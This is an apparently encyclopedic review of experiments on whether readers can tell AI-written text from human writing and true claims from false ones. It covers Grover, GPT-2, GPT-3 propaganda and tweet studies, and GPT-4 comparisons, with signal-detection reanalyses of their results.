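# Human inability to tell AI-generated text and falsehoods from human writing

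## What the experiments measure: authorship, credibility and truth

Researchers have shown readers news articles, tweets, essays, reviews and application letters, some written by people and some by AI systems, and asked who wrote each one. Most readers do little better than guessing. In some experiments, researchers also asked whether readers believed the claims in the texts. Readers accepted AI-written falsehoods about as readily as human-written ones, or slightly more readily.

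Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify AI-generated text, images or voices. Accuracy varied widely but clustered around chance, and only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%. Many of the studies were small, some with fewer than ten judges, which is too few to reliably detect a modest skill. A few readers did very well, including two assessors of applications to a physical therapy programme who identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI content has become harder to recognise since January 2025. The report cites a study in which participants mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

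For the public, the worry is that anyone can now cheaply produce false reviews, news or health advice, with nothing in the prose to warn readers. The problem also matters to the growing number of people whose job includes checking an AI system's output before it is used. They already know that a machine wrote the text, but they may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

### How a language model writes

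A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. Based on the text so far, it computes a probability for each one that could come next, selects one, adds it and repeats. It is trained on large amounts of text to give high probability to the continuations that occur there. Grammar, tone and the structure of a news report recur in millions of documents, so the model learns them thoroughly. The year a small town's railway station opened may appear once or never, so the model gives several years about the same probability. It will usually supply a year anyway, and even if the year is wrong, the sentence will read just as smoothly.

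Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student facing a hard exam question. They argue that training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so even the best systems keep guessing. A later stage of training, in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, can add another fault because, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

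The output is still somewhat related to the truth, because true statements are common in the training text. *The System Hallucination Scale* also mentions evidence that larger models can assess their own answers reasonably well on some kinds of question. But the fluency of the output does not depend on the facts being right, so a reader cannot treat it as a sign of accuracy.

### Three questions about one text

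Suppose a climber and a language model each write two short texts about cooking pasta in the mountains. All four are invented for illustration.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Climber** | "Pasta takes ages up at the hut. Water boils cooler that high, so give it a few more minutes." | "Pasta's done in no time up at the hut. Water boils hotter that high, so take it off early." |
| **Language model** | "Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature and pasta needs longer to cook." | "Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a higher temperature and pasta needs less time to cook." |

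Authorship detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text, which here means telling the upper row from the lower. Truth discernment is how well a reader separates true texts from false ones, here the left column from the right. A reader can have one skill without the other. A cook from the high Andes would easily sort the columns but might have no idea about the rows. A teacher who reads chatbot homework all week could do the reverse.

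A credibility rating measures how believable or trustworthy a reader finds a text, whether or not it is true, so it has no correct answer. If readers rate the model's false text above the climber's false text, the model's version of the error is more persuasive. The ratings do not show that readers cannot tell the model's error from the model's accurate text, because they may have rated the accurate text higher still.

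Experiments that ask only "real or fake?" don't separate judgments of authorship from judgments of truth. A reader who answers "fake" to an accurate text written by a model may mean that a machine wrote it, which is right, or that its content is false, which is wrong. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) avoided this problem by giving participants one slider for the source of a news fragment, from machine to human, and another for its authenticity, from fake to legitimate. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) also asked two questions about every tweet, one about its accuracy and one about its author.

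Definitions of false content also vary. In this report, misinformation means false or misleading content, and disinformation means misinformation spread with intent to deceive. The climber who misremembers his physics has produced misinformation, while someone who knows the claim is false and has a model write it for a thousand social media accounts is spreading disinformation. Many authors use the terms more loosely. Spitale and colleagues, for example, also count unintentionally misleading content as disinformation. The difference hardly matters for the reader's task, because the text doesn't reveal the writer's intent.

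An overseer is a person who reads an AI system's output to check, approve or correct what the system does, such as a doctor who signs off a drafted letter or a programmer who reviews generated code. Overseers already know that the AI wrote the text, so they only need to distinguish its true text from its false text. People's failure to detect authorship therefore doesn't directly show how well an overseer will do.

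### Separating skill from habit

A reader can answer correctly because she perceives a difference between the two kinds of text or because she habitually gives the answer that happens to be right. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception and later to memory, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a model in which each item leaves an impression of some strength, and the person says "yes" when the impression exceeds a threshold. For authorship, the impression is how machine-like a text seems, and "yes" means "a machine wrote this".

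Two numbers describe the performance completely. The hit rate, H, is the share of target texts that the reader correctly flags; with machine text as the target, it is the share of machine texts that she labels "machine". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other texts, the human ones, that she wrongly flags. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and response bias is

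c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. When a reader flags human and machine text as machine-written equally often, d′ is 0 and her answers carry no information about the author. d′ grows as the hit rate rises above the false-alarm rate. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, gives the example of a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, for which d′ is 4.65. The measure c is positive when the reader leans towards answering "human" and negative when she leans towards "machine".

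The tweet experiment shows why both numbers are useful. Participants recognised 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of those by GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. They therefore labelled 37% of the tweets from each source as AI, so H and F are both 0.37, d′ is 0 and c is about +0.33. They scored higher on human tweets only because they tended to answer "human" regardless of the source.

The same formulas apply to judgements of truth. Batailler and colleagues treat real news as the target, so H is the share of true items that a reader accepts as true, and F is the share of false items that the reader accepts as true. A positive c then means that the reader tends to answer "false".

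Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% when half the texts come from each source. Studies often report only the percentage of correct answers and compare it with chance, but this is a cruder measure than d′. Suppose one reader flags 70% of machine texts and 30% of human texts, while a more cautious reader flags 45% and 5%. With equal numbers of both kinds, each reader is right 70% of the time. Yet d′ is 1.05 for the first and 1.52 for the second, who flags fewer texts but is seldom wrong about those she flags.

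Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of response bias only if readers' impressions of both kinds of text follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers need graded ratings to check this, because they can't tell from yes-or-no answers. Small differences in d′ between readers with very different answering habits are therefore somewhat suspect.

### The reader who calls everything human

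A reader who labels all of 100 texts "human" scores 50% if machines wrote half of them, 0% if machines wrote them all, and 100% if people wrote them all. Her score depends only on the mix of texts, because she gives the same answer whoever wrote them.

In the mixed set, both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate are 0. The function z has no finite value at 0, but according to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers treat two rates of 0 as a d′ of 0. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of human and AI teammates, uses another remedy, which here means adding 0.5 to each count of "machine" answers and 1 to each number of texts. Both of her rates then become 0.5/51, so d′ is 0 and c is about +2.33, which fairly describes her as having no discrimination and a very strong lean towards "human". In the set written entirely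 by machines, d′ does not exist, because there are no human texts for her to flag wrongly and so she has no false-alarm rate.

A study that shows people only machine texts therefore measures how often they say "machine", not how well they tell machine text from human text. It can also rank readers in the wrong order. On machine texts alone, the bolder of the two readers described earlier would score 70% and the cautious one 45%, although the cautious one is better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

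Unequal numbers are less of a problem than a missing category, because each rate is calculated from only one kind of text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies these measures to language models acting as judges, could therefore compute d′ from 239 AI chats and 61 human ones. But the smaller group has to be large enough to give a stable rate. In the study by Loth and colleagues, about 98% of the fragments were machine-generated, so the conclusion that participants could not tell the difference is based on very little human text. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 1,054 participants each judged at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports only 2,318. The study's two sliders are a good idea, but its results are weak evidence.

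The same logic holds for truth, with false texts in place of machine texts. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) imagine one study in which participants accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another in which they accept 80% and 50%. Both studies have a gap of 30 percentage points and a d′ of 0.84, so the two groups tell true from false equally well, but the second is more inclined to believe news of either kind. If the researchers had shown only false items, the second group would have looked far more gullible, and nobody would have noticed that it was also much better at recognising true news. At least one experiment on machine-written falsehood, which used ChatGPT's versions of known false news, showed readers only false items. This design can establish which version people find more believable, but not how well they tell truth from falsehood.

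This distinction has changed how researchers interpret results. Early evaluations credited *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach players to spot misinformation, with success. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a later reanalysis of the available experiments, which found that in all but two cases the game made players more likely to answer "false" but no better at telling false headlines from true ones. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, by contrast, time pressure lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% because participants became worse at telling true from false, with no change in their tendency to favor either answer.

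In everyday oversight, a person can have high accuracy without catching any errors. If a system's answers are right 95% of the time, an overseer who approves every answer makes the correct decision 95% of the time.

### The usual experiment

Most of these studies recruit participants online, show each of them a series of short texts and ask for a judgment on each one. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles on news, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Each person rated about 20 items on average, and almost all the data came from online studies. Spitale and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements and showed single tweets under random names, without the profile or posting history that a real user could inspect. Participants usually judge from the text alone, without looking anything up. In the tweet experiment they took between 20 and 29 seconds per tweet on average, which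 leaves little time for checking. Studies of specialists such as surgeons or university teachers use material from their own field, but often have very few judges.

Participants' expectations also affect the results. In one small study in Ramos's review, women who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for women who did not know. Similarly, Pfänder and Altay warn that asking people to rate accuracy may make them pay more attention to it than they would while scrolling through a feed.

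Even so, their results show that difficulty identifying an author need not mean equal difficulty judging the facts. Participants rated true news well above false news, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations, and about 80% of the individuals for whom data were available rated it at least somewhat higher. They were slightly more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Nearly all the false items, however, were human-written stories that fact-checkers had already singled out. Three of the pooled papers instead used unsorted headlines from news outlets. In those papers, discernment was weaker and participants erred towards belief.

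## Machine-written propaganda: Grover, GPT-2 and GPT-3

Researchers began testing machine-written falsehoods on readers in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a headline or an opening sentence in the style of a news report. The company released it in stages, partly out of concern about misuse. Within months, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a model that wrote only news, to study machine-written propaganda before it became common.

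### Grover

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented a model called Grover. A general model such as GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so anyone who wants an article on a particular subject has to write its opening. Grover needs only a few details about the article, which it treats as five fields: the outlet's web domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The user fills in some fields, and the program puts them in a fixed order and adds a marker that opens the field to be written. The model then writes that field piece by piece until it produces the closing marker.

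The user can repeat the procedure to generate the remaining missing parts. In one example, the user provides an outlet (the *New York Times*), a date, and a headline about a link between autism and vaccines. Grover writes the body, which cites a nonexistent study as finding a fivefold risk of autism. It can then make up an author and rewrite the headline to fit the article.

Researchers trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from the 5,000 sites that Google News indexed. They hid fields at random during training so that the model would learn to predict any field from the others. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and took two weeks and about $25,000 to train. When writing, Grover picked each word from the most likely candidates, which together held 96% of the probability. This excluded the very improbable words that make machine text incoherent.

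To test readers, the researchers assembled four groups of 100 articles. People had written two of the groups, one of news from outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian* and one of propaganda from five sites, including InfoWars and Natural News. Grover generated the other two, one from the details of news articles and one from the details of propaganda articles. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness.

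Grover's ordinary news scored below the human news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human propaganda, with an average trustworthiness of 2.42 against 2.19 (p = 0.01). The human propaganda came from five websites with a poor reputation, a much lower standard than the work of journalists.

The wording of the questions also limits the result. To rate trustworthiness, raters answered "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" An article could get full marks for sounding like a newspaper, whatever it claimed. The content question asked only whether the article made sense. Raters gave 3 out of 3 for content to a machine-written article in the style of the *Guardian* that described a speech by Dominic Raab, a Conservative politician, as a Labour ploy. They did not have to say whether the claims were true or who had written the articles, so the experiment measured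 only how credible the articles seemed.

A pair of articles against fluoride in drinking water shows how much style can matter. The human version, from Natural News, is full of indignant questions and breaks off to advertise a colloidal silver mouthwash. It scored 1.7 for trustworthiness, while Grover's version scored 2.7. Grover's version reads like a sober health report and attributes invented findings to the US Geological Survey, although it ends with a warning about a nonexistent "fluoride vaccine". The researchers had asked Grover to write this article in the style of the *Huffington Post*, which they classed as mainstream, so the higher score may owe as much to the change of outlet as to Grover's handling of the argument.

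Raters also found that Grover's propaganda matched its headlines less well than human propaganda did, scoring it 2.64 against 2.85 on a separate three-point scale. The researchers checked this in case Grover was not using the details it was given. Both scores are high, so Grover mostly kept to the subject. But an article that strays from an outrageous headline may well be tamer, and readers would then trust it more partly because it did less to promote the headline's claim.

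### GPT-2 and the *New York Times*

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested OpenAI's GPT-2 in three experiments. The first compared machine-written stories with an original news story, the second examined the role of readers' party loyalties, and the third compared versions of GPT-2 of different sizes. The researchers were not wholly independent of OpenAI, which gave them early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage.

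Six months after announcing GPT-2, while still deciding how much of it to release, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. This is a harder comparison than Grover's because the human text came from a respected newspaper.

The GPT-2 texts that readers saw had been hand-picked, though. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, the researchers generated 20 texts with each of three versions of the model, which had 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the three or four most readable from each set. Readers considered the selected stories from even the smallest of these versions credible about 66% of the time. A propagandist could realistically select articles in the same way, since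 generating 20 costs almost nothing. But the selection also means that the scores partly reflect the judgment of whoever chose the texts, and readers would presumably have thought less of unselected GPT-2 output.

The credibility score combined separate ratings for clarity, accuracy and believability, so a text could gain credibility simply by being clear. The researchers also asked readers to explain their ratings in their own words. Many had noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. In a commentary for Brookings, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain add that readers could spot grammatical or factual errors and still conclude that a story was authentic. Human journalists also make mistakes, so readers who assume that a person wrote the text can easily excuse an error.

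Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are "largely incapable" of distinguishing AI text from human text. The credibility figures alone could not establish this, because readers who find two articles equally credible may still know which one a machine wrote. The other two main findings are that readers' party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, and that reading the machine-written text did little to change their views on foreign policy.

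### GPT-3 and real propaganda

Participants in the Grover and GPT-2 studies had mostly judged the articles. The next large experiment tested whether machine-written propaganda changes what people think. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 about claims from real covert campaigns.

They started from six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each, they wrote a plain sentence stating its main point, which they called the thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. They describe several of the six as false or debatable.

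GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style and length. The researchers discarded outputs that were too short or too long but applied no other filter, so these articles were a fairer sample of the model's work than the selected GPT-2 stories.

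Each respondent first said how far they agreed with the theses on four of the six topics, without reading anything. They then read one article on each of the other two topics, either an original or a machine version, and answered the same question. Since the topics were assigned at random, the answers given without an article show how far readers would have agreed had they read nothing.

| What respondents had read | Agreed with the thesis |
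|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points. GPT-3's articles, written with almost no human help, raised it by 19 points, about five-sixths as much. The results were fairly similar across parties, age groups and news habits.

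When one person read the 18 machine-written articles and removed the two that never made the intended claim, the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. Better prompts had a similar effect. The original propaganda contained typing and grammar mistakes, so the researchers corrected the three sample articles and gave GPT-3 their own plain thesis in place of the excerpt. Agreement then reached 46.4%, which was also not significantly different from the originals.

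The 52.7% figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers chose the best article on each topic using the same survey answers that they then reported. Part of a chosen article's lead is luck, and the originals couldn't benefit in the same way because there was only one version of each. A propagandist could also test drafts on a sample of readers and choose the best, but its lead would probably shrink with a new audience.

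Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also favour GPT-3 in general. They gave the model the main point in its prompt and then asked readers about that point, whereas some of the originals made several points. To check for wider weaknesses, they also asked whether each article was trustworthy and well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on both questions, but this was again a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy.

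### Rated trust and changed belief

That 38.7% is surprising because more readers agreed with the original propaganda's claims than thought the article trustworthy. At least 8 or 9 in every 100 readers must have agreed with the claim without thinking the article trustworthy.

A credibility rating records how believable readers find a text. Measuring whether the text changed their beliefs requires a control group of similar people who have not read it. A text's credibility rating may not match its effect on beliefs. Someone who reads a slanted article about drone strikes may see that the writer has an agenda and still come away thinking that most strikes hit civilians, because she knows nothing else about the subject. Someone else may find an article on trade policy credible and keep his opinion, because he has already weighed those facts.

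This helps to reconcile the GPT-2 and GPT-3 results. Most readers rated GPT-2's stories as credible, but their policy views hardly changed. Agreement with the original propaganda's claims nearly doubled among its readers, although most of them did not call it trustworthy. The experiments also measured different kinds of belief. A view on foreign policy rests on values, party and years of news, so one article can do little to change it. But few Americans would have had a settled opinion on who had offered to pay for part of the border wall.

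Some of the rise in agreement may be shallow, because respondents answered in the same survey in which they read the article. A few may have been repeating what they had just read, and the experiment did not measure how many still agreed a week later. This problem affects the human and machine articles alike, so the finding that GPT-3 came close to the originals is more secure than the size of either effect.

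Propaganda can do harm even when it changes opinions only slightly. Kreps and McCain point out in their commentary that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench existing attitudes. Another aim may be to produce so much noise that people stop listening to the news. A survey that measures changes of opinion would miss both effects.

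Goldstein and colleagues had no matching set of true articles, so they did not measure truth discernment. Their figures do show that readers can accept a claim from a text they distrust, so a low credibility rating is poor evidence that a falsehood failed to persuade them.

### Later models and a working propaganda site

GPT-3 was already old when these results appeared in February 2024. Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well, and called for more research on them in a policy brief that September. The closest study to a replication so far examines a real campaign, but it also involves GPT-3.

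Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets, largely the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it switched to rewriting articles with a language model. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that attributed the article to OpenAI's GPT-3 and another that described the tone as critical of American support for Ukraine. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the site covered a wider range of topics.

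To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed them to Americans recruited online. The 880 participants included in the analysis rated their agreement with an article's thesis, as in the earlier experiment, and also the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the website about equally credible for both periods.

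This result is more realistic than the earlier one but harder to interpret. DC Weekly changed its sources when it adopted AI, taking much more from Fox News and Russian state media, so the two sets of articles differ in more than authorship. With ten articles on each side, a modest difference could also have gone undetected. The evidence that the model was GPT-3 comes from the site's own leaked note. Still, the operators seem to have published far more without any obvious loss of persuasiveness.

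*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4, against human persuasion experts. In an experiment with 4,955 participants, GPT-4's messages on divisive American political issues rivalled the experts' messages and outperformed them on some issues. Instructing GPT-4 to imitate the language and beliefs of a political party did not make it significantly more persuasive overall. The messages were openly argumentative rather than covert propaganda, so the study provides little evidence about false news. It does suggest that the Iranian and Russian writers' poor English was not the only reason GPT-3 nearly matched them.

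Telling readers that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive, according to the title of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). This finding is consistent with the gap between judging a text and being persuaded by it.

Propagandists have since moved to models newer than GPT-3. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compares French articles attributed to Storm-1516, an influence campaign, with articles from the newspaper group behind *Ouest-France*. Leaked prompts and repetitive wording point to machine authorship, and further tests suggest that the most likely source was Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. The paper investigates the texts' origin and persuasion techniques, but not how many readers believed them. Measuring that would take an experiment like Goldstein's with articles from a current model.

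## GPT-3's tweets about health and science

Unlike Goldstein and colleagues, who used only propaganda, Spitale and colleagues tested both true and false tweets from Twitter users and from GPT-3. They surveyed readers in October and November 2022 and concluded that the model both informs and "disinforms" people better than humans do. Other writers have mostly repeated the claim about disinformation, which the data support only in a narrow sense.

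### Choosing the tweets

The survey covered eleven topics that attract false claims, including climate change, evolution, the flat Earth, vaccines and autism, face masks, 5G and COVID-19, and homeopathy for cancer. For each topic, the researchers asked GPT-3 for about ten true and ten false tweets, with short prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". They also searched Twitter for recent posts by real users. Spitale and Germani then independently labelled every tweet, counting it as false if it contained even one wrong claim. They kept only tweets on which they agreed, and chose five true and five false ones per topic from each source. This gave them 55 true and 55 false tweets from each source, or 220 in all.

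GPT-3 produced accurate tweets on request in 99 of 101 attempts, but false ones in only 80 of 102. It produced a tweet linking vaccines to autism in three of ten attempts, a low rate that the researchers attribute to the many rebuttals of that claim in its training text. They left the failures out of the survey, so the results on false tweets cover only the successful attempts. A propagandist would discard the failures too. The published counts are puzzling, though, because the survey used five false GPT-3 tweets on every topic, including vaccines and autism, where only three attempts had succeeded.

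Keeping only clear cases also removed the half-truths and matters of opinion that make real feeds hard to judge, so readers probably did better in the survey than they would on Twitter.

The 697 participants came mostly from the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States and Ireland. The researchers promised them a score at the end, which kept most of them from quitting. Each participant judged one tweet per topic, so about 35 people judged each tweet. Each person gave only eleven answers, two or three for each kind of tweet, which is too few to calculate a meaningful d′ for an individual.

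### Readier belief without worse discernment

| | Human tweets | GPT-3 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets judged accurate | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets judged accurate | 8% | 11% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Response bias, c | +0.41 | +0.12 |

Spitale and colleagues report the percentages, but for false tweets they give the share that readers correctly rejected (92% and 89%). The values of d′ and c are calculated with the standard formulas, counting "accurate" as the positive response.

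Readers were more likely to believe tweets written by GPT-3 than tweets written by Twitter users, whether the tweets were true or false. They accepted 11% of GPT-3's false tweets and 8% of the human ones (p = 0.0032), which is the basis for saying that GPT-3 disinforms better. They also accepted more of its true tweets, by a wider margin. The gap in acceptance between true and false tweets was 73 percentage points for GPT-3 and 64 for Twitter users, so readers separated true from false at least as well when GPT-3 had written the tweets.

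Readers leaned towards answering "false" for both sources, but much less so for GPT-3. Its tweets probably sounded more accurate, whether or not they were. Readers are unlikely to have deliberately judged them more leniently, since they couldn't tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. If readers had been as sceptical of GPT-3's tweets as of the human ones, with d′ still at 2.2, they would have accepted only about 6% of its falsehoods, a smaller share than they accepted from people.

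These are rough calculations from averages pooled across hundreds of readers and eleven topics, and they rely on the usual untested assumption of equal spread. The 0.2 difference in d′ is therefore too uncertain to show that readers were better at judging GPT-3's tweets, though it is evidence against their being worse.

If the only concern is how many people accept a given falsehood, the researchers' claim holds for these tweets. They acknowledge that the effect is small but argue that small differences matter when posts reach many people. Among a million readers, a difference of three percentage points would mean 30,000 more people accepting the falsehood. It is less clear that the same difference would appear with another set of tweets.

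Two false tweets fooled more than three-quarters of the people who saw them. Both warned, in almost identical words, that a mask may give "a false sense of security" and lead people to neglect other precautions, which is arguably a defensible claim. The supplement to the preprint by Spitale and colleagues doesn't identify who wrote them, but it was probably GPT-3, since on masks readers recognised the model's false tweets least often of the four kinds and the human false tweets most often. If GPT-3 wrote both, readers would have accepted at most about 8.6% of its falsehoods without them, almost the same as the rate for human falsehoods.

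The results also varied by topic. In six of the eleven, including climate change, evolution and 5G, readers classified GPT-3's false tweets correctly more often than any other kind. On antibiotics, as on masks, they misclassified them more often than any other kind. When the researchers averaged scores by tweet (220) instead of by reader (697), they found no significant difference between human and GPT-3 tweets, although that test combined true and false ones. A pilot survey had shown the same three-point gap for false tweets, but it apparently used the same material, so it adds little evidence about GPT-3's falsehoods in general.

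Others have repeated the finding in stronger terms. The University of Zurich's news release, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, describes the model's false tweets as "harder to detect" and its disinformation as "highly persuasive". *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites the scores for false tweets as implying that GPT-3 was better at misinforming people. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* calls GPT-3's disinformation "more persuasive". The survey measured only whether readers judged the tweets accurate, not whether the tweets changed anyone's mind.

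### Who wrote the tweet?

Readers could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, and labelled 63% of each as human. The same was true when true and false tweets were considered separately. Readers labelled as human 67% of the true human tweets, 66% of the true GPT-3 tweets, and 60% of the false tweets from each source.

Readers correctly identified a tweet's author half the time, whether the tweet was true or false. Spitale and colleagues rightly conclude that accuracy did not affect readers' ability to tell who wrote it. But readers were six or seven percentage points more likely to think a human had written a tweet if it was true, no matter who the author was. Some may have treated an obvious falsehood as a sign of a machine.

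On average, readers took AI text for human about as often as text by actual people, although one of the researchers said in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media* (2023) that they did so more often. Some individual tweets did mislead most readers. More than three-quarters thought a person had written GPT-3's tweet "The earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way!", and about as many thought a machine had written a real user's tweet praising homeopathy as a cancer treatment.

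Taking the survey made participants less confident that they could recognise AI text and more confident that they could recognise disinformation. They rated how easy each task was, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), before judging the tweets and again afterwards, before learning their scores. The average rating fell from 2.69 to 1.70 for recognising AI text (the paper also gives the starting value as 2.79) and rose from 3.05 to 3.49 for recognising disinformation.

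The researchers explain the fall with "resignation theory", which holds that people faced with a mass of hard-to-judge information may stop evaluating it critically. Their data suggest a simpler explanation, that participants' confidence moved closer to their actual performance. It fell for the first task, at which they had no skill, and rose for the second, at which they had considerable skill. People who had given up on judging information would presumably have lost confidence in both.

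### Why GPT-3's tweets seemed more accurate

The researchers suggest that GPT-3's writing was easier to read and understand. Readers spent an average of 20.4 seconds on a GPT-3 tweet and 26.2 seconds on a human one, although the tweets were similar in length. They were slowest on true human tweets, at 29.1 seconds, and fastest on false GPT-3 tweets, at 19.9 seconds. Clearer writing could make both true and false tweets sound more accurate, which fits the results. But the researchers did not measure readability or ask participants which tweets they found clear. Readers may also have been slower with human tweets because those were missing their context.

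Real tweets are often replies. One of the true tweets that readers most often rejected begins "Thanks, my stepmom passed away from cancer after trusting all this stuff", and later calls homeopathy predatory. Fewer than a quarter of readers judged it accurate. Without the earlier messages, it is hard to tell what "all this stuff" refers to or whether the thanks are sarcastic. GPT-3 was instructed to explain a position, so its tweets tended to make sense by themselves. This difference would mainly put true human tweets at a disadvantage, and GPT-3's lead was larger for true tweets (12 points) than for false ones (three points).

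The choice of human tweets therefore also matters for the claim that GPT-3 *informs* better. Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer test would compare GPT-3 with public health institutions, whose staff write for strangers, instead of with random Twitter users. They propose that health campaigns let the model draft messages and have trained people check them, and their data give some support for using human checkers. When they asked GPT-3 to judge the same tweets, it accepted 64% of the true ones and rejected 89% of the false ones, while readers accepted 78% and rejected 90%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.6 for GPT-3 and 2.1 for the readers, but the comparison did not include current models.

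Readers probably did so well with both sources partly because they already knew the topics. By late 2022, most people had heard that the Earth is not flat and that 5G does not cause COVID-19. They could reject a false tweet as soon as they saw which side it took, however well GPT-3 had phrased it. A high d′ on such topics shows that readers know the answers, and they may not do as well on unfamiliar claims.

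An experiment on recent news supports the same conclusion. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 749 American adults to rate how believable they found claims about events after October 2023. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. Participants who received no advice beforehand rated a true claim above a false one 76% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, half the value for the tweets. This may overstate how well they could detect falsehoods, because the true and false claims had different authors and a difference in style could have helped participants tell them apart.

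The researchers taught some participants about common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear, and reminded them that a persuasive claim need not be false. On unfamiliar topics, this widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. On familiar topics, it widened the gap by only 0.04 points, perhaps because readers were already relying on what they knew. The experiment included no falsehoods written by people, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o's were harder to spot. But it suggests that readers' success with the tweets depended a good deal on the choice of topics.

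### Newer models

A later comparison with GPT-4 found the opposite for false claims. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans twenty false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants judged 49.6% of the human statements accurate but only 36.3% of GPT-4's. They were about equally willing to share both, at just under 12%.

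Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of text explains the conflict. Grammatical mistakes can make a human tweet look unreliable, whereas news usually has few of them, whether a human or an AI writes it. How the researchers obtained the statements seems at least as important. Most of the human-written statements came from fact-checking sites or an earlier study of fake news, so they had probably already convinced some people. One claimed that a federal agency had proposed martial law to contain the virus. The researchers told GPT-4 only to "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19", without asking it to be convincing. One of its answers claimed that COVID-19 is less deadly than the flu and needs no special measures, which contradicted years of public health advice.

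The GPT-4 experiment also weakens the argument that people believe text more readily when they read it faster. Participants again responded faster to GPT-4's statements, by about 0.6 seconds, but believed them less. Because every statement was false, the experiment could not measure how well participants told true statements from false ones. GPT-4's lower score might mean that its falsehoods were easier to spot or that its writing was less believable in general.

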